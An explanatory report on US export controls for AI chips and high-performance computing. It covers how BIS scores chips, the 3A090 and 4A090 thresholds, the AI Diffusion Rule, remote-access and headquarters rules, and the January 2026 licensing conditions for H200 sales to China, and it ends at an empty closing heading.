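# Export controls on high-performance computing for AI: how transfers happen and how end users are checked

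## What is being controlled, and in what three ways can it change hands?

Export controls on high-performance computing are government rules about who abroad may obtain very powerful computers, the processors inside them and the knowledge needed to build them. Most of the world's restricted computing hardware falls under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the EAR. Since October 2022, BIS has used these rules mainly to limit China's access to chips used to train AI.

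A customer can get computing power by buying chips or finished machines, by hiring a company to design or build a system, or by renting time on machines that stay in another country. Export law developed to control goods that cross a border, and it applies less clearly to hired expertise and rented machines.

### The machines

A processor is the chip that carries out a computer's instructions. Every laptop has a central processing unit (CPU), which works through a few streams of instructions very fast and suits programs with many decision points. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units, which apply the same operation to many numbers at once. A server is a computer that does work for other machines over a network, and a server for AI typically holds several GPUs alongside its CPUs. A cluster is a group of many servers connected by a fast network. A supercomputer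 is a very large cluster whose parts exchange data quickly enough to work together on a single problem.

Under US law, a supercomputer is a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. Racks six and a half feet high covering 6,400 square feet of floor would fill that volume.

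Builders assemble supercomputers from standard computers, according to *High Performance Computing*, an undated guide from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which maintains guidance for exporters. The CPU or GPU cores are similar to those in ordinary PCs, so the leading companies in supercomputing also lead in PC components. Much of the difficulty is in managing network delays, energy use and cooling. China says its Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer runs entirely on domestic processors. The Center still saw the links between processors as a weak point for Chinese builders, because Nvidia led the world in connecting GPUs.

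The claim about ordinary processors is partly out of date. Today's strongest AI chips are data-centre products that aren't found in laptops, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has rules for chips "designed or marketed for datacenters". However, these chips are still closely related to gaming chips and do the same kind of work.

That work suits very different customers because their problems break down into similar small calculations. A game uses the same short formulas to compute the colour of millions of pixels many times a second. Training an AI model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until its output improves, mostly by multiplying large grids of numbers. Engineers who simulate a warhead divide it into tiny cells and repeatedly recalculate the pressure and temperature in each one. A codebreaker can give each arithmetic unit its own batch of possible keys to test, since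 no test depends on the result of another.

The customers do need different levels of numerical precision. Physical simulations often need 64-bit numbers because rounding errors build up, while AI training can use 16 bits or fewer. A chip that excels at one job can therefore be mediocre at another, and the EAR's score for chips, total processing performance, accounts for both speed and the length of the numbers. The uses still overlap widely. The Center's guide lists the American GPUs that Alibaba, China's largest cloud company, rented out through a single service, which it offered for deep learning, video processing and scientific computing.

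### Why governments restrict them

Governments worry about large numbers of processors rather than single graphics cards, because developers of leading AI models run many thousands of processors for weeks to train a single model, and weapons designers who cannot test a nuclear device need large machines to simulate one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) said its first broad controls on AI chips, issued in October 2022, were meant to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence collection and surveillance. It said China was already using such systems to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics. It also named autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence (the interception of communications and other signals), calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and AI tools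 that track citizens without regard for human rights.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) drew a closer link to AI models. It argued that a model trained on advanced chips can help to improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. If that is right, a chip in a commercial data centre can train a model that is then sent to a weapons laboratory as software, and an inspection of the data centre would find nothing military.

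These are a government's own assertions, and the evidence behind them is uneven. For weapons simulation, BIS could cite earlier decisions in its 2022 rule. In 2015 it had placed four Chinese organisations on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, over supercomputers it believed were used for nuclear explosive work. It added five more in 2019 over military ties and work on exascale machines, which reach a thousand petaflops. In 2023 BIS had no comparable record to cite for its argument about AI models, which concerned what such models could do and what China sought to do with them.

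General-purpose goods also have many legitimate buyers, and companies pointed this out to BIS. One commenter on the 2022 rule estimated that it affected tens of millions of components, programs and other items. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign producers, some of them Chinese, would take the sales that American companies lost. BIS answered that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and meant to keep these as focused as possible.

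### The vocabulary of control

A licence is government permission for a particular transfer. An export sends an item out of the United States, and a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines an in-country transfer as a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country. By that definition, an owner can transfer a machine without moving it, by switching its use from weather forecasting to missile design.

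The end user is the party abroad that receives and ultimately uses an item, and the end use is the purpose it serves. Shipping agents and other intermediaries are not end users. Licence applications to the Bureau of Industry and Security distinguish between the purchaser, who makes the deal, the intermediate consignee, who takes possession along the way, and the ultimate consignee, who receives the goods. A single university might be the purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user, or each role might be filled by a different organisation, only one of which has dealt with the seller.

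To work out whether a sale needs a licence, exporters first ask what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. These questions come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR*, and each corresponds to a kind of control.

Controls on an item depend on its technical characteristics. BIS assigns a code to each type of restricted good on its Commerce Control List, and the main codes for advanced computing are 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Destination controls work together with these codes, usually through a chart that shows which goods need a licence for which countries. For advanced computing, the most important destinations are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which include China. Some of these rules also cover a company in a permitted country if its ultimate parent,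 the firm at the top of its chain of owners, is headquartered in China.

Controls on a user apply to named organisations or categories of them, while controls on a use apply to a purpose, such as work on nuclear weapons or, since 2022, a supercomputer in China. Both can restrict goods that would otherwise need no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns exporters that even low-technology consumer goods may need one when the end user is of concern or the end use is prohibited.

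A seller can identify the item from a data sheet and the destination from a delivery address, but has to make inquiries to learn who the user is and what the use will be. Controls on a use generally apply only where the seller has "knowledge". Under the EAR, knowledge includes both certainty and awareness that a fact is highly likely, and an investigator can infer it from warning signs that the seller ignored. BIS acknowledged in 2022 that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which ties civilian research and industry to defence work, weakens these controls by making restricted end uses harder to recognise. The 2022 rule relied less on what sellers could find out, because it required a licence to export the newly listed chips to China, whoever the buyer was.

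### One laboratory and three routes

The James Martin Center's guide describes three ways a country of concern can gain supercomputing capability. Somebody there can acquire a large number of suitable CPUs or GPUs, contract a company to design and build the machine, or use cloud services, which let customers run programs on a provider's computers over a network. The guide calls for checks on the organisation and the intended use in every case. By its account, the same processors can serve both crash research and warhead research, so only facts about the customer can show which use is intended.

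A hypothetical university laboratory in China studies how metals behave under sudden shock. Car makers pay for its work on crash safety, and a missile institute pays for the rest. The laboratory wants to use a few thousand GPUs, and everything it tells suppliers about crash safety is true.

If the university buys the processors, the seller sees an order with their model and number, a purchaser's name, a delivery address and perhaps a signed statement of the intended use. For the most advanced chips, the item and the destination are enough to show that the sale needs a licence. For weaker chips, the seller has to look into the university. It may find papers that the laboratory published with the missile institute, or it may find only the crash research. If a distributor placed the order, the manufacturer may never have seen the university's name.

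The seller can see even less after delivery. The laboratory can use the servers to simulate both bumpers and warheads, and the seller has no ordinary way to tell. If the laboratory lends some of the servers to the missile institute across town, that is an in-country transfer, but no customs officer will see it. The Center advises keeping high-performance computers and their components away from Chinese organisations with military links. It expects this to be hard because so many Chinese universities work closely with the country's strategic programmes.

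A company that the laboratory hires to design the system learns much more. To plan the machine, the designers need to know how much memory each calculation takes, whether it requires 64-bit arithmetic, how often the processors must exchange data and how much power the building can supply. They may also test the customer's programs, visit the site and return for repairs. A request to tune the machine for simulating metals under higher pressures than any car crash produces should make an experienced engineer ask questions. But crash simulations share methods with that work, and a brief that mentions only cars could be accurate but incomplete.

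The hired company may supply a design or advice instead of chips, and the EAR cover some of that too. "Technology" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's definitions includes the information necessary to develop, produce, install or repair an item, in forms ranging from blueprints to conversation. Passing controlled technology to a foreign engineer inside the United States counts as an export even though nothing leaves the country. The Bureau also has exporters ask what else their customers do, since contracting or financing in support of a weapons project can rule out a deal. Know-how is worth guarding too, since the Center expects Russia, which lacks the capacity to make modern computer hardware, to seek high-performance computing consultants as well as second-hand equipment.

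If the laboratory rents, the machines stay where they are. Its researchers open an account with a cloud provider and work from China on GPUs in, say, Malaysia. Export lawyers call this remote access. The provider sees the name on the account, the payment details, the network addresses from which people log in, and which machines they use, how many and for how long. A customer who rents thousands of GPUs for a month is hard to miss. But the provider usually doesn't know what those GPUs are calculating, because customers expect their programs and data to stay private and providers do not routinely read them. The Center asks providers to check who their customers are and where they are, especially when a customer may be running strategic simulations, though providers are badly placed to notice this. Unlike a seller of hardware, the provider still holds the machines, so it can cut the laboratory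 off on the day it learns about the missile institute.

The company that sold those GPUs to the Malaysian data centre is even further removed, and may know only its own customer. The legal terms also fit this case poorly, because an end user in the EAR "receives" an item as well as using it, and the laboratory has received nothing. The Center warned that organisations anywhere could benefit from controlled hardware in this way without a licence. BIS has since narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, a D:5 country or Macau.

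A single company can also both buy chips and rent out their computing power. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed International, a Singapore firm that provides Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The firm is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Diversion means moving goods to a user, place or use other than the declared one. A buyer who passes every check can similarly rent computing power to others who would fail. For this reason, when BIS opened a path in January 2026 for licensed sales of some advanced chips to China, the conditions in the Federal Register required recipients to screen their own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

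## Which chips and computers are restricted, and how is their power measured?

An exporter can usually tell from a chip's datasheet whether the chip is restricted. BIS converts the chip's advertised speed into a score and compares that score with fixed thresholds. For weaker chips, the size of the silicon matters too. Any server that contains a restricted chip is also restricted.

### How BIS scores a chip

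An AI chip spends most of its time repeating one step, in which it multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) bases total processing performance (TPP) on that step:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of these steps, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically complete in a second. Manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations on their datasheets, so the speed they advertise is normally 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. In BIS's example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

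Including the bit length makes the score harder to inflate. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so a manufacturer can advertise a large gain just by switching to a shorter format. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that a popular estimate known as Huang's law nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress by mixing 16-bit speeds with 4-bit ones.

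A chip that handles several bit lengths gets the highest TPP score that any of them produces. BIS bases TPP on a chip's ordinary "dense" speed, not the doubled speed that Nvidia often advertises for its recent chips. Those chips can reach the higher speed through "sparsity", which means skipping some of the work when at least two of every four numbers are zero.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Only dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips, count towards the area. Manufacturers don't always publish this figure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has analysed more than 900 AI chips and could not find it for some of them.

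Entry 3A090 combines the two measures as follows.

| Part of entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Data-centre chips in 3A090.a face the strictest treatment. Data-centre chips in 3A090.b can qualify for a quicker procedure, as can gaming chips that score 4,800 or more. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt if they score below 4,800. These thresholds date from the 2023 rule, and Morrison Foerster lists no change to them in its summary of the November 2026 rule.

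### The sums for four Nvidia chips

The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip when it went on sale in 2022. The H200 is the same processor with larger, faster memory, and the H20 is a slower version made for China. The B300, released in 2025, belongs to the later Blackwell generation. The table uses Nvidia's advertised speeds, halved where Nvidia quotes them with sparsity.

| Chip | Dense speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Position under 3A090 |
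|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 3A090.a |
| H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | below both parts |
| B300 | about 14,000 at 4 bits | about 56,000 | 3A090.a |

Three of the chips score far above 4,800, so their density makes no difference. The choice of bit length matters for the B300, which would score only about 36,000 on its 8-bit speed. Using the H100's advertised speed without halving it would give 31,664, twice the correct score.

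Nvidia designed a data-centre chip, the H20, that fell just below both limits in 3A090.b. Its TPP of 2,368 keeps it out of the band that starts at 2,400. The other band starts at a TPP of 1,600, so whether it covers the H20 depends on performance density, which must be at least 3.2. The H20's die measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9.

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips was 23.6-fold before recent policy changes and 3.54-fold after them. These figures match the B300's lead over the H20 and the H200, respectively. The second comparison counts the H200 as uncontrolled, but exporting it to China still requires a licence, although BIS now considers applications case by case.

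### Why the 2022 test failed

The first version of 3A090, in October 2022, restricted chips that both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then its standard AI chip, met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

The interconnect test had a reasonable basis, because thousands of chips that train a model together must constantly share results, and slow connections leave them idle. But the rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by changing one. Nvidia released the A800, an A100 with its connection speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second, and then did the same to the H100 to make the H800. Both kept the processing power that mattered for AI.

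Engineers can partly make up for slower connections between chips by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The H800's slower interconnect made training less convenient but did not prevent it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the test in October 2023. The new test dropped interconnect speed, as the National Law Review reported, and restricted any chip whose processing power reached 4,800, which brought the A800 and H800 under 3A090.a. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also described the change as a simplification, after companies complained that only a few specialists could understand the original rule.

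### From chips to whole computers

Entry 4A090 extends the thresholds to computers, circuit boards and other components that contain at least one 3A090 chip. BIS adds up the performance of the processing units on a single chip, but not of separate chips in a server, so under this entry a server with eight H20s is no more restricted than one H20.

Some computers were already on the control list for other reasons, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) marks those that also contain restricted AI chips with the suffix ".z". This labelling initially loosened some controls unintentionally. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), certain powerful computers needed a licence for every country except Canada, but under the 2023 rule the same computers needed one for fewer countries if they contained a restricted AI chip. BIS restored the older requirement in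 April 2024.

That older requirement comes from entry 4A003, which covers computers with an adjusted peak performance above 70 weighted teraflops. To calculate this figure, an exporter takes each processor's peak speed in trillions of operations a second on numbers of 64 bits or more. The exporter multiplies that speed by 0.9 for a vector processor, which works on whole rows of numbers at once, or by 0.3 for any other kind, and adds up the results. Unlike TPP under 4A090, this measure counts all the processors in a machine.

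This measure counts 64-bit arithmetic because scientific simulations need that precision, and ignores work done with the shorter numbers used in AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while their 64-bit speed has taken between 2.05 and 3.79 years to double. They conclude that 64-bit units have become a lower priority for the company.

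The two measures can now rank machines in opposite orders. Each H100 performs at least 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so the GPUs in an eight-chip server exceed the limit, at about 82 weighted teraflops, even with the lower weighting. Each B300 performs only about 1.3 trillion, so eight of them reach about 9 weighted teraflops even with the higher weighting, although each has more than three times the TPP of an H100. A government that relied on adjusted peak performance would therefore restrict the older server but not the newer one, which is better for AI.

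### General-purpose processors above the line

Entry 3A090 covers chips based on what they can do. BIS's list of examples includes GPUs and several kinds of specialised AI chip, but not CPUs. CSET noted that BIS did mention CPUs in a separate control on weaker chips that it updated at the same time. CSET concluded that BIS probably hadn't meant to restrict CPUs, or hadn't expected any to reach the thresholds for years.

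CSET found that three Tachyum Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full licence for export to China. Another 13 processors, all Intel Xeons for data centres, appeared to qualify for a lighter procedure called Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter using this procedure must have a written purchase order and send BIS the chip's TPP, performance density and datasheet. Within 25 calendar days, BIS either confirms that the sale can go ahead or tells the exporter to apply for a licence.

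CPUs are crossing the thresholds because designers have added units that multiply matrices for AI. Running a model on the CPU avoids the delay of moving data to and from a separate AI chip, which matters when a user is waiting for a chatbot to reply. GPUs have also been in short supply. Alibaba's cloud business has advertised Intel's Xeon CPUs as an alternative to dedicated AI chips for running trained models. CSET knew of no significant use of CPUs to train models.

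CPU makers rarely publish a speed in trillions of operations per second, so CSET calculated it by multiplying the operations each core completes per cycle by the number of cores and the number of cycles per second. But a CPU can run at a normal clock speed or a temporarily boosted one, and BIS had not specified which to use. CSET used the boosted speed for all cores where it was available. An exporter who used the normal speed would get a lower figure, which could put the same processor below a threshold.

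CSET gives arguments for and against exempting CPUs. Restrictions may be justified because running finished models on CPUs in China could free scarcer AI chips for training. But Intel earned 27 percent of its 2023 revenue in China, and customers who fear losing access to American CPUs may switch to Chinese designs. Intel and AMD could probably also disable the AI units and keep selling the processors. BIS's January 2025 text of 3A090 neither names nor exempts CPUs, and the November 2026 changes that Morrison Foerster lists don't address them. A CPU that meets the thresholds is therefore still restricted.

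### Weaknesses of a fixed threshold

Manufacturers can design chips to fall below any published limit. CSET lists the H20, L20, L2 and GeForce RTX 4090D among the chips that Nvidia made for China by disabling connections or processing cores, and Intel produced reduced versions of its own AI chips. The RTX 4090D is a gaming product, so it only had to score below 4,800. BIS anticipated some of this in 2023 when it created 3A090.b, which lets it review data-centre chips just below the main limit. Nvidia responded with the H20, which fell below that band too.

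A buyer can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Seven H20s have slightly more TPP than one H100, although they take up more space and need more connections. The performance density rule keeps manufacturers from avoiding the controls by dividing a restricted design into small, efficient chips and selling them in sets. For example, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 and a die of 270 square millimetres has a density of 5.93, so it falls under 3A090.a even though it would take three of them to reach a TPP of 4,800. The rule doesn't cover large, inefficient chips such as the H20, or any chip with a TPP below 1,600.

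BIS uses other controls for large collections of chips. Entry 4A003 covers some equipment designed to link computers at more than 2 gigabytes a second per connection. Separate rules cover supercomputers in countries of concern and, since November 2026, data centres that provide more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies from those countries. The supercomputer and data-centre rules both depend on what the supplier knows about the customer.

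TPP also leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read stored data. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip has to read much of the model from memory again for each new piece of text, and its arithmetic units often sit idle until the data arrives. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes a second and the H100 about 3,350, so the H20 could be faster at some of this work even though its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's. Bandwidth is also a growing constraint because it doubles only about every 3.3 years, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

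Nvidia told investors in April 2025 that the US government had begun to require a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect speed or a combination of the two. BIS had already restricted high-bandwidth memory sold separately, under entry 3A090.c, which excludes memory packaged with a processor.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then added a limit on memory bandwidth to the one on TPP. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000, so BIS appears to have set the limits to fit a product already on sale. The bandwidth figure includes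 all memory connections, wherever the memory is located, except those already counted in the interconnect figure. Applicants must again report interconnect speed, though BIS set no limit on it.

All these scores depend on accurate information about the chip. TPP normally relies on the manufacturer's own claims, but the January 2026 rule requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment. Foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, have more difficulty getting accurate information because a customer may understate the performance of the circuit layout it sends them. Since the January 2025 rule, a foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a unless an approved or authorised designer vouches for its score, or the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. That limit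 rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

Transistor counts are a crude substitute for a speed test, and BIS acknowledges that its quick method of estimating them can give a number well above the true one. But they do help the rules cover CPUs. Under earlier guidance, foundries looked for designs with both high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, and CSET had warned that this would miss most CPUs because few use such memory. The newer presumption can apply to chips without high-bandwidth memory. According to the Federal Register, BIS gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approved status. In November it narrowed the ways foundries can overcome the presumption for designers who are neither approved nor authorised.

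## When does buying chips or servers need a licence, and how is the rule evaded?

If a chip's score makes it restricted, whether a particular sale needs a licence depends on where the chip is going and where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. If the sale needs a licence, the exporter checks for an exception and, if there is none, applies to BIS. BIS may judge the application case by case or start from a presumption of denial, meaning that it expects to refuse.

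Since 19 November 2026, the sale of an H200 has worked out differently for different buyers:

| Buyer | Does the sale need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Chinese company in China | Yes. BIS reviews case by case if the chips leave from the United States and meet a list of conditions. Otherwise it presumes denial. |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| Singaporean company in Singapore | Yes |
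| American company's data centre in Singapore | No, provided the exporter reports the sale |
| German company in Germany | No |

Controls on named organisations, weapons work and large data centres with Chinese customers can still require a licence where the table says "no".

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the H200 for Nvidia. A shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia doesn't pass through the United States, so BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule to control it. Under this rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. For advanced computing, the item must also match a controlled description, such as 3A090 or 4A090.

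Nearly every advanced chip meets the first part of this test. Engineers design chips with software from American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence, and TSMC's factories use American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of each chip. A processor designed by a Chinese company and manufactured by TSMC can therefore be subject to the EAR, although neither company is American.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence for every sale. A German company can receive an H200 from Taiwan without a licence, but the chip remains subject to the EAR in Germany. If the company then sells it to a buyer in China, the sale is a reexport and needs a US licence.

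BIS first applied the rule to advanced computing in 2022, for a limited set of destinations. It extended the rule worldwide in January 2025, and Morrison Foerster notes that it kept that scope in November 2026.

### Where the chips are going

The October 2023 rule required a licence for advanced computing items going to countries in three groups: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (arms embargoes). D:4 then included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS widened the list of countries partly because chips could reach China through other countries.

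In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could keep buying with few limits. Macau and the arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries, from Switzerland to India, could each import computing power up to a basic cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Approved data-centre operators could exceed the cap. The rule also placed the first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

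The case for a worldwide system was that a chip sold anywhere can be resold or rented to a barred user. The caps would have limited the buildup of computing power in countries where BIS had less confidence in the safeguards. But they also applied to friendly countries with no record of diversion, and the industry and American allies protested.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 for the rest, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Shortly before the first deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text, including a worldwide licence requirement, in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear during this period which parts still applied, since some restated older BIS guidance.

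The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 and restored the earlier requirements for the three country groups. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it also added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it said "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

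The five-country requirement doesn't apply to companies headquartered in the United States or with an American ultimate parent, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor has to apply for one. BIS presumably expects less diversion from companies that American courts can easily reach. The exclusion also gives those companies an advantage in some of the fastest-growing markets for data centres.

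BIS also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Companies involved could face temporary export bans or be added to the Entity List.

The requirement took effect on the day of publication. Morrison Foerster reports a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

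### Where the parent company is

A Chinese company could avoid a rule based only on destination by having its chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS addressed this in its October 2023 rule. Since 17 November 2023, advanced computing items have needed a licence anywhere outside the United States if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. This applies even if the recipient has no military connection.

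A seller applying this headquarters rule has to trace the buyer's ownership up to the ultimate parent company. Suppose a company in Thailand belongs to a holding company in Singapore, which belongs to a technology group in Shenzhen. A sale to the Thai company needs a licence because the group is based in Shenzhen, even though the order and payment come from South East Asia and the delivery address is there. A seller who traces the ownership only as far as the holding company will miss the licence requirement.

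The AI Diffusion Rule accidentally put the headquarters requirement in doubt for the most powerful items, those in 3A090.a and 4A090.a. When BIS introduced worldwide licensing in January 2025, it moved the headquarters requirement for these items into the same part of the regulations as the new worldwide requirement. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, which gave exporters reason to ask whether the headquarters requirement had lapsed too. The doubt did not extend to the weaker 3A090.b chips, because their headquarters requirement had stayed in its original place.

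In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the licence requirement based on a company's headquarters predated the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied worldwide. BIS's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule covered only sales to companies with no parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau.

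NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* gives a different account, in which the Commerce Department itself created a loophole in May 2025 and left it open for a year. BIS has the stronger argument on the text, since it never repealed the requirement. But the government announced that it wouldn't enforce one paragraph and took a year to explain that half of it still applied, so it could expect some sellers to interpret the announcement generously. NTD reports that it is unclear how many chips went to Chinese companies abroad during that year.

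The BIS guidance let genuine data-centre operators keep using, storing and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice". A Chinese subsidiary that bought H200s for a data centre in Malaysia in early 2026 could therefore keep running them, but would need a licence to buy more.

### Exceptions

A licence exception lets an exporter ship without applying for a licence if the sale meets set conditions. One exception, Notified Advanced Computing, covers weaker data-centre chips and some gaming chips. Another, Advanced Computing Authorized, covers similar products for some less sensitive destinations without advance notice. Neither exception covers a data-centre chip as powerful as the H200.

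BIS also kept an exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing when it withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. It is meant for private companies outside the countries of concern that receive chips to develop, produce or store them, not to run AI models on them. A chip may cross several borders before anyone uses it, because one company makes the silicon, another packages it with memory and a third builds the server. Malaysia packages many of the world's chips, and sending advanced ones there now requires a licence, so without the exception manufacturers would have to apply for one in the middle of production.

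### The January 2026 route for the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still presumes denial of licence applications for most sales of advanced data-centre chips to China. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers would be able to buy the H200 and similar chips. BIS implemented this on 15 January 2026 by moving some applications to case-by-case review. It said the change would secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

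Meeting the conditions only earns the application a case-by-case review, and BIS can still refuse it. The chip must have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a manufacturer can't design a new product to fit the limits. The buyer must be in China or Macau, and the applicant must satisfy the following conditions:

| Subject | What the applicant must certify or supply |
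|---|---|
| Performance | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The applicant also reports interconnect bandwidth, packaged memory and peak power, and explains any change in specifications since launch. |
| American sales | The number of units shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States |
| American supply | Exports will not delay American customers' orders for advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise serve users in the United States. |
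| Volume | Exports to China and Macau of no more than 50 percent of the product's shipments for use in the United States, measured in TPP |
| Barred uses and users | No military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use. No party on the Entity List or under certain sanctions may take part or have remote access. |
| Customer screening | A description of how the recipient checks its own customers to prevent barred remote access |
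| Remote users | A list of intended cloud customers that are located in, or have a headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela |
| Cloud services | Providers will observe the bars above. They will not pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission, or give barred parties remote access to algorithms trained on them. |
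| Physical security | A description of the security at the recipient's site |
| Testing | An independent American laboratory will check every shipment before it leaves the United States. |

An applicant can promise to supply the certification later, as long as BIS receives it before export. If an application includes neither the certification nor the promise, BIS reverts to a presumption of denial.

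The laboratory must test the chips in the United States and have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. It chooses which chips to sample. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and any exporter using it then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. BIS would still presume that a licence to ship H200s directly from TSMC in Taiwan to Shanghai should be denied, so the chips have to go through the United States first. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) says they would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff when they arrive for testing. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but bringing the chips into the country lets the government tax them as imports.

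The volume limit caps a product's exports to China at half the number shipped to users in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users by the time it applied, it could send up to 500,000 to China. BIS counts American shipments from the product's launch, so a product with a long sales record has a larger allowance than a new one. The limit keeps China's supply of each model below America's, but it doesn't cap China's total across all qualifying models.

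The laboratory test checks the chip's speed, which was the fact least in doubt because Nvidia has little reason to misstate the speed of an H200, a chip it sells all over the world. The conditions about military users, cloud customers and trained models matter more, and the applicant depends largely on what the Chinese recipient says about them. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. That does not specify how it would find out, for example, that a cloud company in Shenzhen had given a missile institute access to a trained model.

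Under these conditions, a Chinese company can qualify for case-by-case review if it installs H200s in Shanghai, but BIS presumes denial if the same company wants them for its data centre in Malaysia, even though American officials might find it easier to visit that site.

### What each government has let through

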